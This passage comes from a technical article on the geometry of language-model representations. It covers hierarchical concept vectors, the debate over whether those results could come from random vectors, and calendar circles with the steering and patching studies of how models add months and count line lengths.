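Park and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B with 27 features, such as male–female, singular–plural and English–French. They estimated each direction by averaging the differences between the words in 4 to 63 pairs. Most directions were nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product, while related ones, such as verb forms, overlapped. The ordinary dot product gave similar results in Llama 2, but in Gemma 2B it did not reflect the words' meanings. When they added the male–female steering direction after the prompt "Long live the", the most likely next word changed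 from "king" to "Queen" or "queen", depending on the strength.

### Animals, mammals and birds

Many features, such as whether a word names an animal, have no opposite, so there are no word pairs that differ only in that feature. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) instead define a vector for "animal" by its effect. Adding it should make animal words more likely without changing the relative odds of different animals.

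Adding a vector **v** to the activation changes the log-odds between two tokens by the dot product of **v** with the difference between their unembedding vectors. Adding the animal vector **ℓ**_animal therefore leaves the odds between animal words such as "dog" and "cat" unchanged only if their unembedding vectors all have the same dot product with it. All non-animal words must also share one value, which a suitable choice of origin makes zero. Park and colleagues then scale the vector so that its squared length equals the value shared by the animal words.

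The vector **ℓ**_mammal − **ℓ**_animal changes the odds between mammals and other animals. Adding "animal" must leave those odds alone, so the two vectors have to be perpendicular in the causal inner product:

$$\boldsymbol{\ell}_{\text{animal}}\perp(\boldsymbol{\ell}_{\text{mammal}}-\boldsymbol{\ell}_{\text{animal}}),\qquad \boldsymbol{\ell}_{\text{animal}}\perp(\boldsymbol{\ell}_{\text{bird}}-\boldsymbol{\ell}_{\text{mammal}})$$

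The mammal and bird vectors are thus each the animal vector plus a perpendicular part. A category's vector is at right angles to the differences within that category, but the mammal and bird vectors should overlap because both contain the animal vector.

Park and colleagues also predict that a set of mutually exclusive categories forms a simplex, which is a triangle for three categories and a tetrahedron for four. If the vectors for "mammal", "bird" and "fish" lay on one line, the model could not make "fish" more likely without changing the odds between "mammal" and "bird". The shape can be irregular, so the prediction requires only that three categories not lie on one line, or four on one plane, which is easy to satisfy in 2,048 dimensions.

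To test for right angles, the researchers used WordNet, a database that arranges English words into nested categories. They kept the categories with at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma 2B, 593 for nouns and 364 for verbs. They estimated each category's vector with linear discriminant analysis, a method for finding a direction along which the category's words have large and nearly equal projections. When they fitted the vectors to 70% of a category's words, the remaining words also projected to about the predicted value, while random words projected to about zero. The cosine similarity between a parent category's vector and the difference between the child and parent vectors was close to zero across the hierarchy. Llama 3 8B gave largely similar results. The right angles in Gemma disappeared when the researchers used the ordinary dot product.

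### Similar pictures from random directions

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, ran the same code on categories that should not show this structure. They made five nonsense categories of roughly 100 unrelated words each. One category included "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine". The plots showed the same right angles and simplices as the plots for animal categories. Animal categories also showed this structure in an untrained model, whose unembedding vectors are random. In a third test, on emotions, words for joy were scattered around zero on the sadness axis, where Golechha and colleagues expected negative values.

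Golechha and colleagues attribute these results to whitening and high dimensionality. If a model has at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening can make all the token vectors exactly perpendicular. They illustrate this with the letters a to f and an invented category, "bleggs", that contains a, b and c. If the whitened letters are perpendicular vectors **a** to **f** of length 1, the scaling rule above gives "blegg" the vector (**a** + **b** + **c**)/3 and the subcategory containing only a the vector **a**. The dot product of "blegg" with **a** is 1/3, and so is its dot product with itself. "Blegg" is therefore perpendicular to the difference between the two vectors, exactly as predicted, even though the category has no meaning.

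Gemma 2B has 256,000 tokens in 2,048 dimensions, so its token vectors cannot all be perpendicular. Whitening still removes most of the overlap. If the whitened vectors have similar lengths, their mean squared cosine is about 1/2,048, which is essentially the lower limit given earlier for vectors spread as evenly as possible. A typical cosine is then about 0.022, whatever the model has learned. Golechha and colleagues argue that a right angle is informative only if the cosine is clearly smaller than this.

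The emotion result is weaker evidence against the theory, because Park and colleagues predict that any word outside a category projects to zero on that category's vector, and joy words are outside "sadness". But the result does show that the method is of little use for finding opposites, since "joy" and "toaster" should both project to zero on the "sadness" vector.

### Controls that separate the cases

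A reader who commented on the objection noticed that the researchers had used the mammal words to calculate both axes of the original animal–mammal plot. Those words would therefore land in the expected corner even if the categories were arbitrary. The version of the paper published in February 2025 does not cite the objection, but it includes controls that address part of it.

In one control, Park and colleagues randomly reassigned the unembedding vectors among the tokens, repeated the measurement, and still found the right angles. They show in an appendix that nested word lists are enough to produce them. Suppose each category vector is approximately the average of its words' vectors, and these are random, nearly perpendicular vectors of squared length *d*. If the parent category has *N* words, its squared length is *d*/*N*. A child with *n* of those words shares *n* vectors with it, so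 their dot product is *nd*/(*nN*), which is also *d*/*N*. The parent is therefore perpendicular to the difference between child and parent.

Another control replaced the parent with a randomly chosen category, and the cosine moved far from zero. This does less to answer the objection than it seems to, because the cosine between **p** and **c** − **p** is −0.71 for any two unrelated, perpendicular vectors **p** and **c** of equal length. The control shows that a child shares something with its own parent, but nested word lists would have the same effect.

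In the decisive control, Park and colleagues broke the nesting by drawing a separate random 70% of the words for each category, so that a child's words were no longer all among its parent's. For random vectors, the averaging argument then gives a cosine of about −0.24 if the child has half the parent's words and −0.16 if it has a quarter. The cosines for the reassigned vectors did drop to around −0.2. Those for the real vectors stayed near zero, because real mammal words, for example, share an "animal" component even when they are not in the same sample.

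Large cosines are also informative. Sibling categories such as "mammal" and "bird" overlapped in the real model but were almost perpendicular after the reassignment. High dimensionality pushes cosines towards zero, so it can't easily explain the overlap. A nonsense category should fail the same checks, because half of an arbitrary word list can't be used to predict the other half.

The controls support the hierarchy result but not the simplices. Random points in a high-dimensional space almost always form a simplex, and Park and colleagues show their simplices only in plots of a few animal categories. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) supports a looser version of the hierarchy result, in which the hierarchy is real and robust but does not require exact right angles. It traces the arrangement to how often words appear near one another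 and finds that successive principal components separate broad categories first, then finer ones.

### What the interventions establish

Park and colleagues also added the difference between two parent categories to the final activation. They then calculated how the log-odds changed, both between the parents and between two categories inside one of them. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over all pairs of words:

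| Contrast added | Change in its own log-odds | Contrast within a category | Change in its log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant → animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal → reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid → solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal → food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist → contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete → player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

The averages fit the prediction, but individual words fit it less closely. A standard deviation of 1.22 means that the odds between a particular mammal and a particular reptile typically rise or fall by a factor of about 3.4. The researchers also fitted these vectors using all the words, including the ones they then tested, and the fitting procedure itself favours equal projections within a category.

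These experiments support the weakest of the three claims, that the features affect the output. The claim that their arrangement predicts effects also holds here, but almost by definition, because adding a vector at the last layer changes the log-odds between two words by a dot product, whatever the prompt. No later layers process the added vector, so the experiments cannot show whether further computation would preserve the relationship. The researchers also did not test whether changing the arrangement changes behaviour.

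The method is also limited to the output layer and to features that single tokens express. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) studies hierarchies in the middle layers, including names that take several tokens, such as Babe Ruth as a baseball player. Those layers have no vocabulary of ready-made vectors to whiten.

### How many features a layer can store and read

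The worst-case bounds of Garg and colleagues apply to the middle layers too. Suppose a model stores *m* features, of which at most *k* are active at once with strengths between −1 and 1, and every reading must be correct to within ε. If later layers read with plain dot products, the number of dimensions *d* needs to be of the order of

$$k^2\log m\ \text{ at most,}\qquad \frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac{m}{k}\ \text{ at least}$$

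with constants that depend on ε.

The upper bound follows from the interference formula. If every cosine is smaller than ε/*k*, then *k* active features together add less than ε to any reading. With the coin-toss vectors described earlier, 4*k*² ln(*m*)/ε² dimensions are enough, so squaring *m*, the total number of features, only doubles the number of dimensions needed. For 65,536 features and an allowed error of one half, 4,096 dimensions guarantee correct readings with four active features, compared with about 100 under the earlier estimate for randomly signed errors.

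Garg and colleagues derive the lower bound from a table of the overlaps between each feature's reading direction and every other feature's writing direction. With too few dimensions, any large group of features must contain a pair that interferes. A result from graph theory then implies that some feature has at least 2*k* others interfering with it. At least *k* of these push its reading the same way, so activating them together produces too large an error. Adding a bias and an activation function to the reading step does not raise the capacity much under these worst-case conditions.

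Garg and colleagues also construct an extreme version of their "cat" and "happy" example, from perpendicular unit vectors **c**₁ to **c**_m, **p** and **q**. They write feature *i* along one vector and read it along another:

$$\mathbf{w}_i=\mathbf{c}_i+\lambda\mathbf{p},\qquad \mathbf{r}_i=\mathbf{c}_i+\lambda\mathbf{q}$$

Each **r**_i has a dot product of 1 with **w**_i and 0 with every other **w**_j, so every reading is perfect. But with λ = 3, any two writing directions have a cosine similarity of 0.9, as do any two reading directions. The cosine similarity between a feature's own reading and writing directions is only 0.1. In the full proof, the vectors are only nearly perpendicular, which lets the construction hold more features than dimensions, with some error.

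Someone who measured only the writing directions would expect severe interference where there is none. Subtracting the average of these directions would remove their shared part, λ**p**, and make them look almost perpendicular without changing the model.

The usual picture returns if the vectors' length is limited. In the example they have length √10, or about 3.2. Garg and colleagues prove that if no reading or writing vector is longer than γ, the cosine between a feature's reading and writing directions is at least (1 − ε)/γ², where ε is the error. For γ = 1 and ε = 0.01, this minimum is 0.99, and the cosine between the writing directions of different features is at most about 0.15. Raising γ to 1.1 loosens these bounds to 0.82 and 0.59. As γ approaches 1 and ε approaches zero, each feature's reading and writing directions converge to a single direction, perpendicular to those of all other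 features.

### Angles taken from a sparse autoencoder

In the middle layers, most directions come from SAEs. Garg and colleagues note that researchers have disagreed about whether the encoder or the decoder weights give a feature's true direction. Both can be right, and the angles between features depend on which set of weights a researcher compares.

The angles between features also depend on how the SAE divides up the activations. Suppose "animal" is a vector of length 1, and "mammal" and "bird" each add a vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to "animal" and to the other addition. One dictionary could contain the complete vectors for "mammal" and "bird", which have a cosine similarity of 0.5. A second could contain "animal" and the two additions, which are all perpendicular. Both reconstruct the activations exactly. The first needs one active coefficient per word and the second needs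 two, so penalising the number of active coefficients favours the first, while penalising overlap favours the second. Park and colleagues recommend looking for the differences between category vectors, such as "mammal" minus "animal", because the complete vectors overlap so much that an SAE may struggle to separate them.

Features that lie on a curve are also a problem for SAEs. Two perpendicular vectors can describe every point on a circle, but only if their coefficients can be negative. SAE coefficients are usually zero or positive, so two such vectors cover only a quarter of the circle. Four vectors in two opposite pairs can cover all of it, with up to two active at a time. If only one can be active, the SAE has to approximate the circle with a ring of separate directions. Six evenly spaced vectors leave an average squared error of 8.6% of the squared radius, and 12 reduce it to 2.3%.

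The circle is the same in each dictionary, but the cosine similarity between neighbouring decoder vectors is 0 with four vectors, 0.5 with six and 0.87 with 12. A list of the texts where each coefficient is highest would show separate features, each covering one stretch of the circle. To find the circle, a researcher has to notice that the features' decoder vectors all lie in one plane.

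## Weekdays and months on a circle

Engels and colleagues examined groups of related decoder vectors in two open models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, to find circles that an SAE had split into separate features. They found the days of the week and the months of the year arranged on circles in calendar order, and showed that moving an activation around the circle changes a model's answers to calendar questions.

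Two later studies of Llama 3.1 8B seem to conflict. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) steered the model along a curve of weekdays and found that its answer changed smoothly, one day at a time. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that the model answers the same kind of question by ordinary addition in base ten. Several researchers worked on both studies.

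### When a feature needs two dimensions

Any circle lies in a plane, and a plane has two axes, so one could always describe a circle as two one-dimensional features. Engels and colleagues needed a criterion for when this description loses something. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two parts, **a** and **b**, that meet at least one of two conditions:

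- The parts are statistically independent, so that p(**a**, **b**) = p(**a**) p(**b**). The latitude and longitude of a place might be an example.
- The feature is a mixture of separate groups of inputs, at least one of which takes up fewer dimensions. Breeds of dog might be an example, if each breed has its own axis and a text activates one breed at a time.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift can separate it into independent parts or make it a mixture. Seven days spaced evenly round a circle are irreducible. A day at angle θ has coordinates cos θ and sin θ. If the first is 1, the second has to be 0, so the two are not independent, and rotating the axes doesn't make them independent. The days do not form a mixture either, because a line can pass through at most two points of a circle, which leaves at least five days off it.

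Real activations never meet these conditions exactly, so the researchers used two scores. The first is the smallest amount of information that one coordinate gives about the other across all rotations, and the second is the largest share of points that fit in a thin band around a line. To find candidates, they grouped SAE decoder vectors by cosine similarity, reconstructed the activations from one group at a time, and plotted the principal components. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the days of the week ranked 9th on a combination of the two scores, the years of the twentieth century 15th, and the months 28th.

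The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component measured how strongly the whole group was active, which set the circle's radius, so the full shape is closer to a cone. Engels and colleagues found few other multi-dimensional features that they could interpret and did not know why. Calendar circles may be unusual, or the researchers may have missed other shapes.

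### Replacing one day with another

To test whether models use the circles, the researchers asked them questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". They used every starting point and every distance up to a full cycle, which gave 49 weekday questions and 144 month questions.

| Model | Weekday questions correct | Month questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
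| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

Random guessing would get 7 of the weekday problems and 12 of the month problems right. GPT-2 has clear circles for both days and months but does no better than chance, so a model can have a clear circle without being able to calculate with it.

Engels and colleagues intervened on the other two models, at the token that names the starting day. For example, to make a model start from Thursday when the question started from Monday, they first found the plane in which the days form a circle, searching within the top five principal components. They then calculated where Thursday should be on an ideal circle, moved the activation there, and replaced everything outside the plane with its average over all the questions. The new activation therefore kept nothing specific to Monday, and its position on the circle came from the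 label "Thursday" rather than from a real Thursday prompt.

In early layers this worked almost as well as replacing the entire activation with one from a Thursday prompt. It usually worked better than copying all five components. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, by which point the models had copied the day to the last token of the question. A plane taken from the SAE features in Mistral's layer 8 did nearly as well as one fitted to the questions. It also transferred better. At layer 6 it still shifted the log-odds towards the new answer by 2.32, while the plane fitted at layer 8 had no effect.

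In a further test on Mistral, the researchers moved the activation to points inside and outside the circle, and the model's answer depended mainly on the point's angle. The activation for "very early on Monday" lay towards Sunday, and the one for "very late on Monday" lay towards Tuesday.

These experiments are good evidence that an activation's position in the plane determines which day the model starts from. They are weaker evidence that the circular order matters. Seven points scattered at random across the plane could also identify the days, if later layers had learned which region belongs to which day. The order would matter if the model added by rotating. Each month would then be a turn of 30 degrees, and "four months after" would be a turn of 120 degrees. November plus four months would reach March without a special step for the end of the year.

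### Circles in word statistics

Prieto and colleagues traced the months' circle in their small networks to the way month names occur together. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the shape for word embeddings, which learn only from how often pairs of words appear near each other. Let P_i be the probability of word *i*, and P_ij the probability of finding words *i* and *j* in the same stretch of text. The embeddings approximately encode the strongest patterns in the matrix

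$$M_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}$$

An entry is positive if two words occur together more often than expected by chance, and negative if they occur together less often. For pairs of months, the entry depends almost entirely on the number of months between them. This produces the sine and cosine that form the circle, followed by pairs of waves that complete two cycles a year, then three, and so on.

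The later pairs matter too. In real text the association between months falls off roughly exponentially with the gap between them. For closely spaced points on a cycle, Karkada and colleagues show that the wave with *n* cycles then has an amplitude of

$$a_n=\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2\pi^2n^2}}$$

where σ measures how slowly the association falls off. Whatever the value of σ, the second wave is at least half as strong as the first, and the third at least a third as strong. The first pair can account for at most 61% of the variance. So a loop that looks like a circle in its two strongest dimensions also bends a good deal through others.

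The researchers deleted every training sentence that mentioned two months, and the months still formed a circle in embeddings of moderate size. The use of many other words varies with the seasons, which is enough to keep the months in order. The same theory predicts that sequences that don't wrap around, such as years or character counts, form an open curve with ripples.

Word embeddings do no arithmetic, so finding such a circle in a language model is no evidence that the model adds by rotating.

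The statistics also explain why distance along such a curve can be more informative than straight-line distance. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, connect distance along the curve to cosine similarity. If two activations have length 1, the squared distance between them is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. If the similarity is 1 − cδ² for two moments a short time δ apart, their activations are √(2c) × δ apart. Adding up these small steps gives a length along the curve that is proportional to time. The straight-line distance, however, stops growing once the activations are perpendicular. The vectors for 1920 and 1950 might therefore be as far apart in a straight line as those for 1920 and 1990, although the second pair is much further apart along the curve.

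### One curve for activations, another for outputs

Wurgaft and colleagues asked whether the curve in activation space corresponds to something in the model's answers. They gave Llama 3.1 8B the 49 weekday questions and recorded its activation at the last token in layer 28. They reduced the activations to 64 principal components, averaged them across questions with the same correct answer, and drew a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. They took the order of the days from the angles of these averages in the first two components instead of specifying it in advance.

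They then did the same for the outputs. An output here is a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for everything else. Before fitting the curve, they took the square root of each probability, because straight-line distance then corresponds to the Hellinger distance,

$$d_H(\mathbf{p},\mathbf{q})=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\,\big\lVert\sqrt{\mathbf{p}}-\sqrt{\mathbf{q}}\big\rVert$$

which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The outputs also formed a loop in calendar order. When the correct answer was Wednesday, the model gave Wednesday most of the probability and spread much of the rest over Tuesday and Thursday.

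For weekdays, distances along the two curves had a correlation of 0.99. Straight-line distances between activations had a weaker correlation, 0.89, with distances along the output curve. For months, the two correlations were 0.89 and 0.53.

Distances along two closed curves are perfectly correlated if both curves pass through the same seven days in the same order and in equal steps, whatever their shapes. This makes the high correlations less surprising. For two further tasks, on letters and ages, the researchers supplied the order themselves, and both correlations were 0.999.

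The lower correlations for straight-line distance are more informative about shape. On a flat circle, straight-line distance would still correlate at 0.99 with the number of steps between days, and at 0.97 for months. The comparison is rough because the measured correlations also include points between the days and between the months. The measured value of 0.53 for months suggests that they lie on a loop that bends through many dimensions, as the theory of Karkada and colleagues predicts for word embeddings.

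### From Monday to Friday

One can steer the answer from Monday to Friday along a straight line between the two days' average activations or along the curve. Going forwards along the curve takes four steps, through Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday. Going backwards takes three, through Sunday and Saturday, and is the shorter of the two routes if the days are evenly spaced.

On a flat circle a straight line wouldn't do much harm. Place the seven days 51.4 degrees apart on a circle of radius 1. Halfway between Monday and Friday, the straight line comes within 0.22 of the centre, but it still points between Saturday and Sunday. Suppose later layers score each day by the dot product of the activation with that day's direction, multiplied by 10, and turn the scores into probabilities. The halfway point then gives these results, with a third arrangement added in which every day has its own perpendicular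 direction:

| Path and arrangement | Monday and Friday, each | Saturday and Sunday, each | Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday, together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along a flat circle | 0.1% | 49.9% | below 0.1% |
| Straight across a flat circle | 8.8% | 39.6% | 3.2% |
| Straight between perpendicular directions | 49.2% | 0.3% | 1.0% |

If the days lie on a flat circle, the straight path from Monday to Friday passes through the days in the right order and only makes the model less certain. If the days have perpendicular directions instead, the path skips the weekend.

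For every pair of days, Wurgaft and colleagues inserted 50 points from each path into the last token of 16 weekday questions and ran the remaining layers. Probability moved through neighbouring days in order along the curve, but along straight lines it jumped between days that were not neighbours, and words unrelated to any weekday sometimes received more probability than any single day. The jumps resemble the third row of the table more than the second, although the last layers are not as simple as the calculation assumes. The seven averages form a ring when plotted in two dimensions, but they also differ in other dimensions that affect the output.

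The researchers measured how unnatural each output was by its distance from the nearest point **q** on the output curve:

$$D(\mathbf{p},\mathbf{q})=-\ln\sum_i\sqrt{p_i\,q_i}$$

Summed over the 50 points, the deviation averaged 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along straight lines. For comparison, an output split evenly between Monday and Friday is about 0.35 away from one that is almost certain of Monday. The straight-line total is less than three times that distance, so straight steering gives fairly natural outputs for most of the way and goes wrong mainly around the jump.

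They also ran the experiment in reverse. They picked 20 target outputs along the output curve and used an optimiser to search for activations that produce them, starting from a straight line. The optimised path bent towards the activation curve. They scored the match with R², which is 1 if the path lies exactly on the curve.

| Task | Deviation along the curve | Deviation along straight lines | Match of optimised path (R²) | Match of straight line (R²) |
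|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The reverse result is more impressive, because the optimiser was given no information about the curve and could have found other activations with the same outputs. But it searched only within 32 principal components of the model's normal activations. The score also counts only the directions in which the activation curve extends, so it leaves out any detours in other directions.

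### Why steering along a curve is not computing with it

Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that the geometry of activations and the geometry of behaviour reflect the same underlying structure. Their evidence is strong for steering, because the shape of the curve predicts which interventions will give orderly answers on these tasks. The evidence is weaker for how the model arrives at its answers.

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and the researchers chose layer 28 because they wanted the answer to be complete by then. An activation that late is close to a list of scores for the next token. The fitted curve passes exactly through the average activation for each day, so it is unsurprising that activations like those that normally produce "Saturday" would also produce it here. A path of short straight segments through the same averages would be a fairer comparison than one long line, because it would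 reach the same days without using any curvature.

The two methods also differed in how much of the activation they replaced. Steering along the curve changed only 64 principal components of each question's activation, while straight steering overwrote all of it, including whatever was specific to the question. This may explain some of the difference in naturalness.

Interventions that push activations outside their normal range are also hard to interpret in general. The model may never reach the midpoint between Monday and Friday in ordinary use, in which case its later layers have had no training on it. Bad outputs there are weak evidence that the model uses the circle, because we would expect them even if it stored the days in an arbitrary arrangement and looked up each answer in a table. Testing whether it calculates by moving around the circle requires examining the layers that do the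 calculation.

### Eight plus six makes February

Feucht and colleagues did this in the same model. They asked questions such as "What month is six months after August?", with distances up to two full cycles, and looked for where the model combines the month with the number.

The errors were a first hint that Llama 3.1 8B does not add months by rotating around a circle. If it did, it should be as accurate on November plus four months as on January plus four. It was right every time when the answer fell within the same year and 55% of the time when the answer fell in the next year. The gap was similar for weekdays (95% and 65%) and for hours on a 24-hour clock (100% and 61%).

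We can't settle this question from errors alone. When Engels and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, the previous version of the model, it got 143 of 144 month questions right, even though 78 of the 144 go past the end of the year. Their test used different wording, scoring and distances, so the penalty for passing December may depend on how the model is tested.

The main evidence comes from patching experiments, in which the researchers searched for small subspaces at the last token that they could copy from one question to another with a predictable effect. For example, copying only the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should give December. Just before the block of neurons in layer 18, they could swap the starting month 93% of the time and the number of months 98% of the time. Just after it, swapping the starting month mostly stopped working, but they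 could swap the answer, so the model had combined the month and the number in that block. Yet they found no reliable circle of months at the last token until layers 22 to 25.

Patching activations from "6+8=" into a month question made the model answer "February", the month that corresponds to 14. Such patches worked about as often as the model answers ordinary month questions correctly. In the opposite direction, patching from "six months after August" into an addition problem produced 14, or sometimes 114. Across these patches, the model gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and it never answered with a month. Month questions with the same answer but different sums, such as 9 and 21 for September, produced different numbers. Even when the model had answered the month question wrongly, the patch often produced the correct sum. In those cases, the model had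 added correctly but failed to convert the result into a month.

The numbers themselves lie on circles, but these repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 units. On the circle with period 10, each unit is a turn of 36 degrees. To add six months to August, the eighth month, the model adds 216 degrees to 288. The total is 504 degrees, equivalent to 144, which is the position of 4, the last digit of 14. On a twelve-month circle, August would be at 240 degrees and six months would be a turn of 180, which add up to 60 degrees, or February. The model uses the first method, so it then has to convert 14 into a month, while the twelve-month circle would give the answer in one step.

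Feucht and colleagues traced most of the addition in layer 18 to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer. They fall into groups that each calculate the sum on a circle with a single period. Switching off all 28 lowered accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the layer lowered it only to 86%. Two of the 28 track whether the sum is odd or even, and without them the model gave more probability to the months on either side of the correct one.

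Steering confirmed that the number circles affect month questions. The researchers located the circles using only addition problems. When they changed the angles during a month question to represent a different sum, the answer changed to the corresponding month. But they had to make the circles ten times larger than normal, which suggests that these features do not fully control the later layers. The weekday results are also inconsistent, since the patches made sense only if Monday counts as 5, while steering worked best with Saturday as 0. The account covers only one model and only forward addition.

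### What the twelve-month circle does

The two studies of Llama 3.1 8B are compatible because they cover different layers. The model computes the sum at layer 18 using number circles. The circle of answers appears at the last token several layers later, and Wurgaft and colleagues steered along the corresponding loop at layer 28.

Feucht and colleagues also found a circle across the layers at the earlier token that names the starting month. Interventions by Engels and colleagues on related models suggest that this circle helps identify the month. The model must then convert "August" to 8. Nobody has shown whether it gets the number from the circle or from a separate association between the month and its number. Either way, the order of the months around the circle seems to play no part in the addition.

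The circle could still help convert 14 into February, a step that Feucht and colleagues did not analyse. If the model wrapped the number line around a twelve-month circle, 2, 14 and 26 would all land on February. But the conversion would then be equally easy for all three, whereas accuracy fell from 100% for sums up to 12 to 68% for sums from 13 to 24 and 31% for larger sums.

In late layers, the loop may mainly reflect uncertainty. An activation that leads to "September", with some probability for August and October, has to resemble the activations for those two months. Wurgaft and colleagues found signs of this in Llama 3.1 70B. When they grouped weekday questions by how many days the model had to add, each group formed its own ring, and together the rings made up a curved cylinder. The model was less certain when it had to add more days. Steering around each of the first three rings kept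 the days in order, but the answers became less certain with each successive ring.

Other tasks may use calendar positions more directly. In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026) gave several open models, mostly of 2 to 3 billion parameters, short texts about three people and dates, and asked questions such as who took a bus first. Adding noise to the subspace that holds the dates made the answers worse, while the same amount of noise in random subspaces had little effect. This shows that the models need the information in the subspace, but not whether they need its arrangement, because the noise destroys both.

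Their results also give a reason to doubt that the circle suits the task. A circle described the dates best even when the question was who came first. A straight line would be more useful for that question, because a circle puts 31 December next to 1 January. Separate clusters fitted better when the question was who was born in a particular season. The arrangement therefore changes with the question, but it isn't always the one the calculation would seem to need.

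None of these experiments changed the arrangement of the months while keeping each month readable. Todd and colleagues came closer by fine-tuning towards an ideal shape.

### Curves and layouts learned from the prompt

Models learn the order of weekdays and months from their training text. They can also form ordered arrangements while reading a prompt, which again raises the question of whether they use the arrangement.

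In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied a model's beliefs, meaning the probabilities it assigns after reading some evidence. They had a Llama 3.2 model continue a series of numbers drawn from a bell curve. Its activations for different averages and spreads lay on curved surfaces. Steering in a straight line tended to change both the average and the spread, while steering along the surface kept them better separated.

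For example, suppose the goal is to move a model's belief from an average of 40 to an average of 60 while keeping the standard deviation at 5. If an intervention halfway along produces an equal mixture of the starting and final beliefs, the average is 50 as intended, but the standard deviation rises to 11.2. The model then assigns most of its probability to numbers near 40 or 60 and little to numbers near 50.

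Such arrangements can also be artificial. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Core Francisco Park and colleagues (2025) assigned unrelated words such as "film" and "rain" to the points of a grid, then showed models a long list of words produced by a random walk between neighbouring points. Once the models had seen enough of the list, their activations for the words took on the layout of the grid. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a surface to such a layout for a 25-word grid in Llama 3.1 8B. Moving along one direction of the surface shifted the model's predictions up or down the grid with little sideways movement, while steering in a straight line again caused jumps. Since the model couldn't have learned this grid from ordinary text, the match between activations and outputs can't come from the training data alone.

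The task is favourable, however, because the next word in the list is always a neighbour on the grid. A model that predicts the list well will have similar outputs for nearby points, and activations that lead to similar outputs may well lie close together. Using the grid for some other purpose is harder. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) found that open models could encode a new layout from the prompt but still do poorly on simple tasks that required them to apply it.

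## Counting characters to decide when to break a line

Llama 3.1 8B has a circle of months but does its month arithmetic another way. Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to make fuller use of such shapes when it predicts where a line of text should end. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) traced this calculation through the model, from the lengths of individual tokens to the decision to start a new line. (Anthropic released the original version in October 2025.)

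Emails, source code and court rulings often have lines of limited length, so a model that predicts such text has to predict the line breaks too. Suppose the limit is 50 characters and the current line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten more with its space and full stop, so the model should start a new line. If the atomic number were 50, the next word would be "tin", which would fit.

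A human reader can see how much room is left on a line, but the model receives only a list of tokens, without their lengths or a layout. It has to work out how many characters the line already contains, how many remain, how long the next word will be, and how long lines are allowed to be. It has to infer that limit from earlier lines. One line in this example has 49 characters, and the next word, "the", would have brought it to 53, so the limit must lie between 49 and 52. Gurnee and colleagues did not establish how the model combines such clues from several lines.

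To test Haiku, the researchers removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability at every width.

### From token lengths to a count

The vector that the model assigns to each token already contains information about the token's length. To add up the lengths of several tokens, the model uses attention heads, which move information between tokens. An attention head gives a weight to the current token and each earlier one, takes a weighted average of information from those tokens, and adds the result to the current token's activation.

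A head's attention weights sum to 1, so it can't add up token lengths, but it can use the last line break as a reference point. Gurnee and colleagues describe one head in the first layer that gives nearly all its weight to the line break for about the first four tokens of a line, and writes an estimate of 5 to 20 characters into the activation. Further along the line, it spreads its weight over the last four to eight tokens and writes an estimate of about 40 characters, adjusted down if those tokens are short and up if they are long.

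Other heads make the same switch at different distances from the line break. The output of each first-layer head lies almost on a straight line in activation space, but the sum of these outputs traces a curve. Five of these heads together predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads from the first two layers reach 0.97.

The researchers first noticed the character count in individual features. They used a crosscoder with 10 million features, which is a relative of the SAE that learns one dictionary for several layers. Ten of the features responded to how far along the line a token was. For example, one was active between roughly 35 and 55 characters, and another between 45 and 65. These ranges widen as the count grows, and they overlap, so usually two features are active at once.

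These features cover a single curve, much as a ring of SAE features can cover a circle. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer 2 activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that six principal components captured 95% of the variance between the averages. In the first three components, the curve looks like a helix. The ten features alone reproduce the curve closely, with slight kinks near each feature's direction.

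### Why the count lies on a curve

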